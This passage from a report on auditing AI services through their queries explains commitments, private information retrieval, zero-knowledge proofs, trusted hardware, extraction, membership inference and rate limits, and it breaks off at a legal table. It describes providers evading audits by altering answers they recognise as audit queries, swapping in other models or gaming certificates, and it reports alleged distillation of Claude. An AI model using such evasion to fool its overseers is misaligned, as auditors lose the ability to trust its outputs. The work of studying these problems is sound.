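### Secret queries and reproducible audits

Secrecy protects private labels and stops the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will compare. But other researchers can't fully check an audit without seeing its queries, labels and answers. The auditor can partly resolve this conflict by waiting to publish until the provider has answered.

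A remaining problem is that reusing queries makes an audit less reliable. Once the queries are public, anyone can repeat the analysis or resend them, but a provider with a flexible model can keep its answers to those queries while changing its other decisions. A successful rerun then shows little more than that the provider has kept its earlier answers. Withholding the queries from publication doesn't solve this, because the provider has already received them and may have stored them. The auditor should therefore assume that each set of queries is secret only until its first use.

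#### Committing to the queries in advance

An auditor can register a plan in advance without revealing it by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a hash. Before the audit, the auditor publishes the hash of a file containing the queries, labels, threshold and analysis script. Afterwards, the auditor publishes the file itself. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed, because finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible.

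The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise a provider might be able to guess the contents. If the file held just one of 2,000 possible application forms, the provider could hash all 2,000 and see which code matched.

A hash doesn't show that the queries were representative or that nobody leaked them. It also doesn't stop an auditor from committing to twenty plans and publishing only the one with the most striking result. A public register that lists every commitment under the auditor's name would make this visible. If the audit uses real people's records, the auditor may not be able to publish the file, but could let a second auditor inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

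#### Drawing new queries by a public procedure

The auditor can also publish the method of choosing queries and draw a new set for each round. The method might include a list of applicant types, their shares of the population and a program that uses a starting number, or seed, to select 1,000 applicants. Yan and Zhang point out that a randomised audit becomes deterministic once the seed is fixed. Anyone with the seed, the program and the recorded answers can therefore reconstruct every query, even if each one depended on earlier answers.

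An auditor can generate queries from a seed that combines the numbers from a future lottery draw with a secret number whose hash is already public. Because the auditor can't predict the draw, it can't choose convenient queries. The secret number keeps the provider from computing the whole audit set before answering, which it could do if the seed came from the public draw alone.

The remedies allow different checks and leave different gaps:

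| Remedy | What others can check | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash first | The auditor didn't change the plan | Alter answers that it recognises as part of an audit |
| Publish everything afterwards | The calculation and each reported answer | Preserve the published answers and change others |
| Draw new queries each round | Whether the finding holds for a new sample | Alter answers during the new round |

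None of these remedies makes an individual answer honest, so the auditor should combine them with private labels or a second source. For the lender, a full round could go as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of labelled applications and divide it into separate parts for future rounds.
2. Publish the program, the hash of this round's part and the hash of a secret number.
3. After the next lottery draw, combine its numbers with the secret number and select the applications.
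4. Send them through the official interface in random order, and resend a randomly chosen subset through ordinary accounts.
5. Publish the secret number, the applications, the labels and all the answers, as far as privacy law allows.
6. Use a new part of the pool for the next round.

The supply of labelled applications is the main limit on this plan. A pool of 6,000 would last for six rounds of 1,000. Another team could repeat the analysis of any finished round exactly, but it would need unused applications from the pool to check whether the lender still behaves the same way.

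## Hiding the audit queries and proving the answers with cryptography

Private labels and second sources help the auditor catch false answers, but the provider still sees every query and can choose which answers to alter. Private information retrieval hides which queries count towards the audit, so the provider can no longer single them out. Zero-knowledge proofs let the provider show that its answers came from one fixed model without disclosing the model.

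### Fetching an answer without revealing which one

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a person fetch one entry from a database without the owner learning which one. The simplest method is to download the whole database, but this reveals every entry. Another method sends less data by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

Suppose the lender has decided four applications, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the auditor wants the third decision. The auditor writes this choice as 0, 0, 1, 0. To encrypt each digit b, the auditor picks a secret odd number, here 101, and computes

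b + 2r + 101k,

with a new small random r and a new random k for every digit:

| Application | Lender's decision | Auditor's digit | Number sent to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 2 × 3 + 101 × 7 = 713 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 2 × 1 + 101 × 12 = 1,214 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 2 + 101 × 5 = 510 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 2 × 4 + 101 × 9 = 917 |

The lender adds up the numbers for the approved applications and returns 713 + 510 + 917 = 2,140. The auditor divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 19, which is odd, so the third decision was an approval. A refusal would have made the total 1,630 and the remainder 14, which is even. The lender sees four numbers but can't tell directly which digit was 1. With numbers this small, the lender could guess the secret, so real systems use much larger ones and a different encryption scheme.

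The lender has to include every decision in the calculation, because it could leave one out only if it knew the auditor didn't want it. The work therefore grows with the size of the database, although newer schemes do most of it before the first query arrives.

### The R²esPIR protocol

Godinot and colleagues use PIR in R²esPIR, their 2026 protocol for auditing deceptive providers:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of inputs. Either can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
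2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table.
3. The provider sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to this table.
4. The auditor draws the audit set at random from the candidates and fetches those answers by PIR. A cryptographic check confirms that they come from the committed table.
5. The auditor computes the parity gap on the audit set and compares it with the limit. The auditor also checks any canaries.

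The provider learns the candidate set and the number of retrievals, but not which answers the auditor fetched. The auditor sees all the candidate inputs and, according to Godinot and colleagues, learns only the answers in the audit set. Standard PIR doesn't guarantee this, because it protects the person asking but not the rest of the database. In the scheme they use, each reply contains an encrypted column of the table, which the auditor can decrypt and read in full. Their experiments fetch half of all answers, which would almost certainly include answers from every column. The provider would need an additional safeguard to keep the other half private.

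Fetching one answer took 1.1 milliseconds and about 8 KiB of traffic with a 128 KiB table, and 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB with an 8 GiB table, not counting the time needed to label the candidates and prepare the digest. The largest candidate set in the experiments had 36,450 yes-or-no answers, which fit into less than 5 KiB. At the rate for the 128 KiB table, fetching half of them would take about 20 seconds and 146 MiB of traffic. Sending the whole table would be far quicker, so the only reason to use PIR here is to limit what the auditor learns.

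### How often R²esPIR exposes manipulation

Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a provider would have to alter to hide half of its parity gap. They used models trained on records of credit card clients, the COMPAS data, and HateDay, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech. The audit set was always half the size of the candidate set. The table compares R²esPIR with an ordinary audit in which the provider knows the audit set. Both audits use 50 canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised:

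| Data and groups | True gap | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, R²esPIR | Detected, ordinary audit | Detected, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 14.8 points | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

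The provider alters roughly four times as many answers, but across twice as many inputs, so the share of false answers only doubles. A canary's chance of exposing the provider depends on this share, so doubling the candidate set again would double the number of alterations without making detection more likely. Detection rates are higher entirely because the provider is assumed to remove its whole gap under R²esPIR but only half of it in the ordinary audit.

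The HateDay row shows how little R²esPIR helps when the gap is small and one group is rare.

### Does the provider have to alter that many answers?

The assumption that the provider removes its whole gap comes from a theorem about random samples. The gap in a hidden audit set may be larger than the gap among all candidates, so a cautious provider leaves a safety margin. If n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set, and the provider accepts a probability δ of failing, the theorem sets the margin at

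γ = √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min).

This is the Hoeffding calculation for sample sizes solved for the error. A provider whose gap among the candidates is at most the limit minus γ passes with probability at least 1 − δ. As in an ordinary audit, each alteration reduces the gap by at most 1/N_min, where N_min is now the size of the smaller group among the candidates. Reaching the target therefore takes at least

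(|gap| − limit + γ) × N_min

alterations.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that R²esPIR forces a deceptive provider to alter substantially more answers, and describe their result as a lower bound on the effort needed to pass. Their proof shows only that meeting the target is sufficient for a high chance of passing, and that doing so takes a certain number of alterations. A provider might miss the target and still pass with the same probability, so the proof doesn't establish either claim.

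The COMPAS audit by race is an example. The limit is 0.082, half of the true gap, and the provider wants an 80% chance of passing. With 473 people in the smaller group of the audit set, the margin is

√(2 ln 20/473) ≈ 0.113.

The target is then 0.082 − 0.113 = −0.031, which is impossible because the size of a gap can't be negative. Godinot and colleagues note that this happens in some of their configurations, and instead report the number of alterations that would bring the gap to zero. The margin actually exceeds the limit in all seven configurations they tested, so none of the detection rates for R²esPIR comes from the theorem's formula.

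A tighter bound in the paper's appendix takes into account that the auditor samples half of a finite set. It reduces the margin to about 0.068, so 143 alterations are enough for an 80% chance of passing, and the reported 156 can't be necessary. Even 143 is cautious. If approval rates are near 50%, the gap in the audit set has a standard error of about 2 points around the gap among the candidates, and a normal approximation gives these results:

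| Provider's strategy | Altered answers | Passes the gap test | Caught by 50 canaries | Passes and isn't caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, known audit set | 39 | 100% | 68% | 32% |
| R²esPIR, gap reduced to the limit | 78 | About 50% | 68% | 16% |
| R²esPIR, small safety margin | 94 | About 80% | 75% | 20% |
| R²esPIR, gap removed | 156 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

R²esPIR still lowers the provider's best chance of cheating undetected from 32% to about 20%. But this is a smaller improvement than the reported detection rates suggest, because a rational provider wouldn't remove the whole gap.

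The provider also knows the whole candidate set, so it can label every candidate with a fair model that it never uses for customers. Hiding the audit set does not prevent this, so the auditor again depends on canaries. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead run its model on encrypted inputs chosen by the auditor, so they would not need to share a candidate set. Running the model this way is much slower, because every layer of a neural network needs encrypted calculations.

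### Proving a statement without revealing the data

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Suppose the lender has a secret number, 7, and has published 2⁷ mod 23 = 13, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. It can prove that it knows the secret as follows:

1. The lender picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
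2. The auditor replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The lender computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic.)
4. The auditor checks that 2³ mod 23 equals 16 × 13³ mod 23. Both are 8.

A lender that didn't know the secret could prepare a correct reply to only one of the eleven challenges, so repeating the exchange would soon expose it. The reply doesn't reveal the 7 because the random number masks it. Real proofs use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret by trial and error.

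A model's weights are also secret numbers, and its calculations consist mostly of additions and multiplications. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, just as an auditor can commit to its queries by publishing a hash. The provider can then prove statements about the committed model, for example that the model gives a certain answer to a certain application, or that its parity gap on a dataset is within a limit.

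A valid proof can still mislead if the dataset is badly chosen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider that knows the test data in advance can obtain a certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that is less than 30% accurate on fresh data.

### What three proof systems establish

Proof systems for fairness and related properties differ in what they prove, so their speeds are not directly comparable:

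| System | Statement proved | Largest model | Time for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OATH | The parity gap among customers' recorded decisions is within the limit, and a sample of those decisions came from the committed model | 42.5 million weights (estimated) | About 112 days per million decisions |
| FairZK | The model has a certain fairness score, computed from its weights and group statistics | 47 million weights | 343 seconds |
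| PANDA | No small change to one given input changes the decision | 2.9 million weights | Under six minutes per input |

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) computes a fairness score from the model's weights and statistics such as the difference between two groups' average incomes, without running the model on individual applicants. It uses the weights to calculate how much each layer could magnify that difference. The score is an upper limit on the parity gap for any population with those statistics. The proof for the largest model was 1,175 MB and took about 16 seconds to check.

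The limit is too loose, because a parity gap can't exceed 1 and every score that Zhang and colleagues report is above 1. One neural network trained on German credit data had a gap of 0.087 and a score of about 2,022. The researchers found that fairer models of the same design tend to get lower scores, and they suggest comparing a model's score with those of public reference models. A regulator could make such comparisons, but couldn't use the scores to verify that a lender's gap is below 5 percentage points.

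*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, which proves a guarantee for one applicant at a time. For a lender, it would prove that everyone whose details differ from this applicant's by at most a fixed amount gets the same decision. This is close to individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated alike. But if the form codes group membership as 0 or 1, a guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 doesn't cover a switch from one group to the other. The guarantee also gives no information about the gap between groups.

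PANDA can also fail to certify an applicant for whom the guarantee holds, so a missing proof isn't evidence of a violation. On the larger networks, producing a proof took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as the same check without cryptography. These times were measured without the zero-knowledge layer, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only a small constant factor.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proves the statement closest to an ordinary fairness rule, but it is the slowest for large models. It needed about 1.6 hours of computing per million decisions for a network with only 130 weights. Its times for larger networks are estimates based on the speed of an existing proof system.

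### Linking the committed model to the one that customers use

A proof about a committed model doesn't cover decisions about customers if the provider makes them with another model. A lender could commit to a fair model, validly prove that its gap is 2 points, and still run an unfair one on its website.

The provider could attach a proof to every decision, but this is slow. Franzese and colleagues estimate that one proof for a network with 42.5 million weights would take about nine minutes. For language models, *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that zkLLM needs up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 4,000 calls in the earlier audit of a lender's language model could take 42 days.

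OATH instead collects evidence from customers as they use the service and checks a sample later:

1. The provider commits to a model and proves that its gap is within the limit on a set of calibration data.
2. Each customer sends a signed application, and the provider returns a signed decision. The customer's software then sends the auditor a hash of both. This step takes about a quarter of a second.
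3. At the audit, the provider commits to its full record of applications and decisions, and proves that the gap across all of them is within the limit.
4. The auditor picks ν decisions at random from each group. For each one, the provider proves that the committed model produced it and that it matches the customer's hash.

The record contains the lender's actual applicants, so the auditor doesn't have to guess their mix of incomes. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* that certificates based on a fixed dataset can't guarantee fairness when the population changes.

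Each sampled decision works like a canary, except that the proof supplies the true answer. To shift the gap by e, the provider has to falsify at least a share e/2 of the records in one of the groups. The chance of catching it is therefore at least

1 − (1 − e/2)^ν.

With 3,800 decisions from each group, a provider that shifts the gap by 1 point has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the chance is still below 1%. The 2024 paper also gives the 5 in a billion figure for a 1-point shift with 1,000 decisions per group, but the formula gives 0.7% in that case.

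These guarantees assume that customers send their hashes and enter correct details, and that the provider, the auditor and the customers don't collude. They also assume that nobody can create fake customers. Otherwise, a lender could shrink its recorded gap in approval rates by approving a few thousand invented applicants from the disadvantaged group. The certificate also doesn't cover decisions made outside the recorded process, such as when a lender's website turns away everyone under 21 before creating an application.

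*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies similar spot checks to language models. The provider publishes a hash of its model and sends each answer with a commitment to the model's internal scores, so an auditor can later check randomly chosen answers. The provider needs to store only about 1 KB per token and can delete the data after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran. In the design from *Attestable Audits* (2025), the provider loads its encrypted model into such an environment and the auditor loads the test. Users can later send requests to a protected copy of the model and verify that it is the model that was audited.

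In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), only the checking runs in protected hardware. The provider records intermediate results as the model computes an answer. The customer then has the protected hardware recompute selected parts. If the provider substituted a different model, the results don't match. Trusted hardware requires much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machines.

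### Why the provider has to cooperate

An outside auditor can't apply any of these methods to an ordinary website. R²esPIR requires the lender to label thousands of candidates and answer encrypted requests. A zero-knowledge proof requires it to run the prover on its secret weights, and trusted hardware requires it to move its model to suitable machines. Model Equality Testing is the only defence against model substitution covered in *From Models to Services* that customers can run by themselves.

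A regulator may be able to make the lender take part, but a journalist usually can't and has to rely on private labels or a second source.

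## What audit queries reveal and how they bear on security

Every answer in an ordinary audit discloses something about the provider's model, although cryptography can limit what the auditor learns. Le Merrer's group at Inria has a research project on this disclosure. The project's job advertisement, *Post-Doctoral Research Visit F/M From AI audits to AI security*, argues that every audit amounts to "the leak of a feature" of the model in use and is therefore a potential threat. For the lender, the leaked feature might be its model's demographic parity gap.

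Audits and attacks look similar. Auditors and attackers both query a model they can't inspect, and both want to send few queries, auditors to avoid disrupting the service and attackers to avoid detection. According to Inria, the main difference is that an auditor usually wants a precise estimate of one property, while an attacker wants a broad picture of the model to copy or evade it.

A scheme from *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit a model's explanations, makes the similarity concrete. It describes an attack by six items, and an audit of the lender can match an attempt to copy its model on five of them:

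| | Auditor | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Estimate the parity gap | Reproduce the decisions |
| Knowledge of the model | The application form | The application form |
| Output | "Approve" or "refuse" | "Approve" or "refuse" |
| Explanations | One sentence per refusal | One sentence per refusal |
| Other data | Census figures on income | Census figures on income |
| Query budget | 7,012 applications | 7,012 applications |

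A lender can't tell from its logs why someone sent queries to its algorithm. It could check whether the sender has permission, but an undercover auditor won't have any.

However, a leak isn't always a security problem. A lender whose decisions show an unlawful gap between groups has a commercial interest in hiding it, but the people it refuses have a stronger claim to know about it. The security threat comes mostly from the other information that answers to audit queries reveal.

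### Ranking what an observer can learn

Inria plans to arrange attacks in an "information gain hierarchy", starting with those that assume and reveal the least and showing how they combine into larger ones. In an example from Inria's *PhD Position F/M From stealthy AI audits to stealthy AI attacks* (2025), one fingerprint can show whether a service still runs a compliant model, but a series would let a competitor follow the model's development. Knowing which model is running would also let an attacker choose methods suited to it.

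Inria has not yet produced its hierarchy, but plans to model it on Herlihy's hierarchy in computer science. Herlihy's ranks the operations that parallel processes use to coordinate by how many processes can reach agreement with them. The analogy is loose, because weak operations in Herlihy's hierarchy can't be combined to do what a stronger one does, whereas Inria expects small attacks to add up.

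Information theory offers one way to fill it in. If N possibilities are equally likely, learning which one is true provides log₂ N bits. The table gives the most that an observer can learn on average in five cases:

| What the observer learns | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One predicate | Whether the lender's gap exceeds 5 points | 1 |
| A rate | The gap to the nearest 5 points, from −100 to 100 | log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 |
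| The model's identity | Which of 237 known models is answering | log₂ 237 ≈ 7.9 |
| Membership | Whether one borrower's record was in the training data | 1 |
| A working copy | Every decision on a form with 2,000 possible entries | 2,000 |

An auditor with a working copy of the model can measure the rate and use it to reach a verdict on any limit. Knowing which model the lender uses gives the auditor the rate only if someone has already measured it for that model. Membership, meaning whose records the lender used, doesn't fit into this order because neither the rate nor the verdict reveals it. A copy that reproduces only the model's decisions may not reveal it either.

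These figures cover only the audits' conclusions, but the auditor also has the answers behind them. An audit of 800 applications may produce a 1-bit verdict but record up to 800 bits of answers. "The leak of a feature" therefore understates the information available to the auditor and to anyone who downloads the published answers.

How much those answers reveal about the model depends on what the observer already knew. Ajarra and Basu define identity leakage as

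log₂(number of candidate models before the audit / number that still fit the answers).

If an audit reduces 1,000 candidate algorithms to 20, it leaks log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits. If a lender uses one of 1,024 possible income thresholds, the answers to ten well-chosen queries leak all 10 bits, and another 790 answers leak nothing more.

#### Why bits misstate harm

If a clinic trained a model on the records of people treated for addiction, the single bit confirming that a named person was in the data reveals that the person was treated for addiction. A parity gap contains more information, 5.4 bits, but reveals nothing about any individual.

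A few bits can also lead an observer to a full copy of a model. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) identifies language models by asking them for random sequences of two symbols. Models are bad at this, and their biases differ with the weights, temperature and system prompt. Among 237 versions of 25 open-weight models, the method identifies the right one 77% of the time with 32 queries, compared with at most 33% for an earlier fingerprinting method. If all versions are equally likely, this accuracy means the answers give at least 5.3 bits of information about which version is running. An observer who identifies an open-weight model can then download its billions of weights.

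### Which models an observer can tell apart

Inria intends to build its hierarchy on distinguishability, an idea from the theory of distributed computing. Two models are indistinguishable to an observer if both would have produced everything the observer saw. If answers are partly random, models can be strongly or weakly distinguishable, depending on how much their probabilities of giving each answer differ.

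Consider again the lender that approves everyone whose monthly income reaches one of six thresholds. For thresholds of €1,000, €1,500, €2,000, €2,500, €3,000 and €3,500, the parity gaps were 0, 5, 15, 25, 20 and 10 points. The six possible models form 15 pairs:

| What the observer sees | Thresholds that remain indistinguishable | Pairs told apart | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gap exceeds 12 points | €1,000, €1,500 and €3,500; also €2,000, €2,500 and €3,000 | 9 | 1.0 |
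| Decisions at €1,500 and €3,000 | €1,000 and €1,500; also €2,000, €2,500 and €3,000 | 11 | 1.5 |
| The exact gap | None | 15 | 2.6 |

The exact gap, though only one feature of the model, reveals the whole model because each threshold has a different gap. If the auditor publishes a gap of 25 points, a competitor who knows the applicants' incomes can infer that the threshold is €2,500. A neural network would be much safer because a vast number of different networks share any given gap.

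The table also suggests that an ideal audit would separate only the pairs of models it needs to. To enforce a 12-point limit, the auditor has to tell every compliant model from every non-compliant one, which accounts for nine pairs. Separating any other pair leaks information the auditor doesn't need. The decisions at €1,500 and €3,000 always settle the legal question, because the lender violates the limit only if it refuses the first applicant and approves the second. But they also separate two pairs of compliant models, which reveals whether a compliant lender has a high threshold (€3,500, if it refuses both applicants) or a low one (if it approves both).

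### Model extraction and membership inference

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to build another that behaves like it. Query access can be enough, and the copy is the same kind of model as an auditor's surrogate. How easy the copying is depends on what the interface returns as well as what it hides. *SoK* describes services that keep their weights secret but return gradients, which show how each input affects the output. Such a service can be far easier to copy than one that returns only decisions, although both count as black boxes.

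Theory suggests that keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection. Ajarra and Basu cite a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that conditional queries let an attacker efficiently learn any low-rank language model, meaning one whose predictions have a simple underlying structure. Conditional queries give more control than ordinary chat access.

In the largest recent case, described in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to improve their own models. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations as allegations. The figures don't measure how much of Claude's ability, if any, the other models may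 have gained.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models often behave differently on examples they have seen. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that returns an unusually confident diagnosis for someone's file, which suggests it may have trained on that file. Such a test requires only inputs and outputs. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as those with full access, because the best strategy depends mainly on the model's error on that record.

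In the comparison in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), black-box access is enough to infer general properties of a training set, but the method for inferring a hidden attribute of one person requires access to the model's internals.

A membership test can work well on average and still be poor evidence about an individual. Suppose it flags 10% of the people in the training data and 1% of everyone else. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the data, the test flags about 10 of them and 99 others, so only 9% of the flagged people were in the data. If half of the candidates were in the data, about 91% of the flagged people would be members, and the attacker would learn much more from a flag.

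### How audits serve and strain security

Security specialists usually distinguish three goals: confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). Audits can help or hinder each one.

#### Confidentiality

Privacy testing uses attacks for protection. In June 2025, CNIL, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital expertise unit PEReN and a research project led by Inria started PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). They planned to spend 18 months developing a software library that tests whether someone could extract training data from a model or re-identify people in that data. The partners invited organisations to try the library on their own models from April 2026 and planned to publish it that autumn.

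According to CNIL, a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board says that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because models can memorise that data. To show that a model is anonymous and so falls outside the regulation, a provider will very often have to show that it resists extraction tests. Researchers have published many such tests, but CNIL found them scattered, hard to use in industry and not standardised.

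PANAME also shows that a privacy audit carries privacy risks. The tests may count as processing personal data, so participants have to work in a secure environment, restrict access, keep records and base no decision about an individual on the results. The provider normally runs the library on its own model and can give it anything from precomputed predictions to the whole model. This is much safer than inviting outsiders to attack a public service, but outsiders then depend on the provider to report the results.

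A successful attack can refute a mathematical privacy claim. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can affect the result of training. In its basic form, with parameter ε, any membership test must satisfy

share of members flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members flagged.

Apart from sampling error, a test that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members implies that ε is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so a provider's claim that ε = 1 would be false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes membership inference as a common tool for such audits. Membership inference also depends on distinguishability, in this case between a model trained with a given record and one trained without it.

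An unsuccessful attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) points out that an audit based on extraction relies on the same capability as an adversary, so any bound on the harm an adversary can do also limits what the audit can conclude. An auditor who extracts nothing with 1,000 prompts has not ruled out success with a million. The paper also considers a provider that makes a model pass a test of its error on secret text even though the text can still be recovered.

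#### Integrity

Change tests can also protect a model's owner. In Le Merrer's account, the owner chooses key inputs while it still has full access to the model, then sends them to the deployed copy to check for tampering.

Fingerprints of exact versions could also let regulators reuse their results when a service runs a version they have already evaluated. The earlier fingerprinting method usually mistook models with their safety behaviour removed for the originals. Richardeau and colleagues' method does this less often, but it is much worse at recognising versions it has never seen. When 10% of the versions were new, it found 41% of them, and only 23% of its warnings were correct. Among 1,000 services with 100 new versions, a regulator would have to investigate about 178 warnings, about 137 of them false, and would still miss 59 new versions.

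Audits can harm a model's integrity if the provider trains on the queries. A lender that later trains its model on past applications might include the auditor's invented ones, and the model could then learn patterns that don't exist. The auditor can prevent this by giving the lender a list of the test applications after the audit, so that the lender can exclude them.

#### Availability

The audit of the lender's language model needed 4,000 calls. Spread over a day, that is one call every 22 seconds, which is a negligible load for a large service. Measuring a whole platform creates a heavier load. The crawler in the shadow-banning study could test 100 profiles a second, so its 2.5 million profiles would have taken about seven hours at full speed. A small provider might struggle with that load, particularly if several auditors ran their audits at once.

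### The dispute over rate limits

Providers limit queries to prevent copying, protect personal data and control costs. The allegations about Claude support the case for limits, since someone who can send millions of queries can extract much more than an audit result. Attackers don't have to identify themselves, so providers have to set limits before they know who is sending the queries.

Auditors reply that the same query limits prevent audits. If the lender allowed 100 applications a day, the 7,012 applications needed to measure its gap to within 5 points would take 71 days, and the lender might change its model before then. With a total cap of 500, an auditor who measured a gap of 12 points would have a margin of error of about 8.6 points, so they couldn't show that the gap exceeded 5. Both limits would still let a competitor copy a simple income threshold, which takes ten applications.

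Caps per account also separate auditors from copyists poorly. The campaigns Anthropic describes averaged about 670 exchanges per account, though some accounts may have sent far more. A cap of 1,000 would therefore stop an auditor who sent 4,000 calls from one account, but not the average account in those campaigns. Total volume is a better signal, because the campaigns' 16 million exchanges are 4,000 times as many as the audit needed, but the provider first has to work out which accounts belong together.

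Le Merrer and Trédan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, add that auditors work with black-box access because they have to. Some companies have recommended this kind of audit. In 2021, Google argued to the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. A provider that makes this argument has little basis for refusing the queries that such an audit requires.

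#### False answers as a defence

Blocking an attacker reveals that the provider has noticed the attack. Inria's *PhD Position F/M Defending deployed AI models* (2026) therefore proposes studying a defence in which the provider gives suspected attackers misleading answers instead. This is the same technique as audit manipulation, used here for protection, and an auditor mistaken for an attacker would also receive misleading answers.

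If the lender randomly reversed 10% of its decisions for suspicious accounts, the measured gap would shrink to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 80% of its true size, from 12 points to 9.6. In an audit with five canaries, there would be a 41% chance that at least one got the wrong answer, and the auditor might accuse the lender of hiding discrimination. If the lender told a regulator the reversal rate, the regulator could correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.8, but would need about 56% more queries for the same precision. This correction would not work for a predicate audit in which one counterexample decides the verdict.

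Inria lists whether such defences can coexist with legitimate audits as an open question. A provider that uses them secretly can also use them as an excuse for false answers.

### Compromises between access and secrecy

Vetted access gives approved auditors a higher query limit than ordinary users. This lets them send enough queries but identifies them to the provider, which can then more easily prepare special answers. An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating some of the queries through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers. In the earlier example, 1% of honest answers differed for innocent reasons, so the auditor raised an alarm only at seven or more mismatches. With 300 comparisons, the auditor still had a 95% chance of detecting that the lender had altered 3% of its answers. The lender could therefore allow 7,012 applications through the vetted route while keeping a cap of 500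 for everyone else. A regulator or another independent body should approve the auditors, since a provider that chooses its own can exclude its critics.

Vetted auditors could also get deeper access without being able to copy the model's weights. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any test on the system, including tests that use its internal calculations. Secure rooms, legal agreements and purpose-built interfaces can reduce the risk of leaks. Le Merrer and Trédan warn that each extra piece of information from the provider makes an audit more efficient but gives the provider another opportunity to mislead. They recommend relying on as few disclosures as possible and having legal powers to verify them.

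Query caps work best when they follow from the purpose of the audit. A regulator could calculate the sample size from the required precision, then allow some extra queries for failed requests and consistency checks. If the auditor doesn't need scores or explanations, the provider could return only decisions. A cap set this way limits copying of complex models but not of very simple ones, as the ten-query threshold shows.

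Ajarra and Basu propose a comparison service that returns only the differences between applicants' decisions. In their experiments, this exposed fewer individual decisions than reconstructing the model did. They also prove that choosing a small set of comparisons that identifies the model is computationally hard in general.

That protection fails whenever the two applicants get different decisions, because the comparison shows which one was approved and which was refused. With approval rates of 65% and 53%, this happens for about 49% of random pairs. At those rates, each comparison carries up to 1.47 bits on average, compared with 1.93 for the two separate decisions. The protection is weaker with more groups, because a single difference reveals every decision in the set. The hardness result doesn't help much either, since an attacker can succeed without finding the smallest possible set of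 queries.

A protocol that releases only the verdict, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the gap is within the limit, leaks at most 1 bit per verdict. The limit has to be fixed in advance, because an auditor who could choose a new one each time could find the gap to the nearest 5 points from six verdicts, and the threshold of the lender with six possible models from three.

Releasing only the verdict also disadvantages everyone but the provider, because nobody can reanalyse the answers with another metric or search them for an unexpected pattern, such as a hidden rule against applicants under 21. It is therefore reasonable for routine checks of a settled rule, but poorly suited to an exploratory audit.

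## Permission to test and the value of results as evidence

Auditors vetted by a regulator have written permission to send queries. Most outside auditors don't, and their work may break the provider's terms of service. YouTube's terms, for example, forbid automated access except in specific situations. If an outside auditor without permission wants a court to act on a finding, it matters whether the auditor may run the test, whether the court will admit the result, and how much weight the court will give it.

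Le Merrer and colleagues consider all three under French civil procedure as it stood in early 2022. They find that the two kinds of audit have different legal strengths:

| | Predicate audit | Exploratory audit |
|---|---|---|
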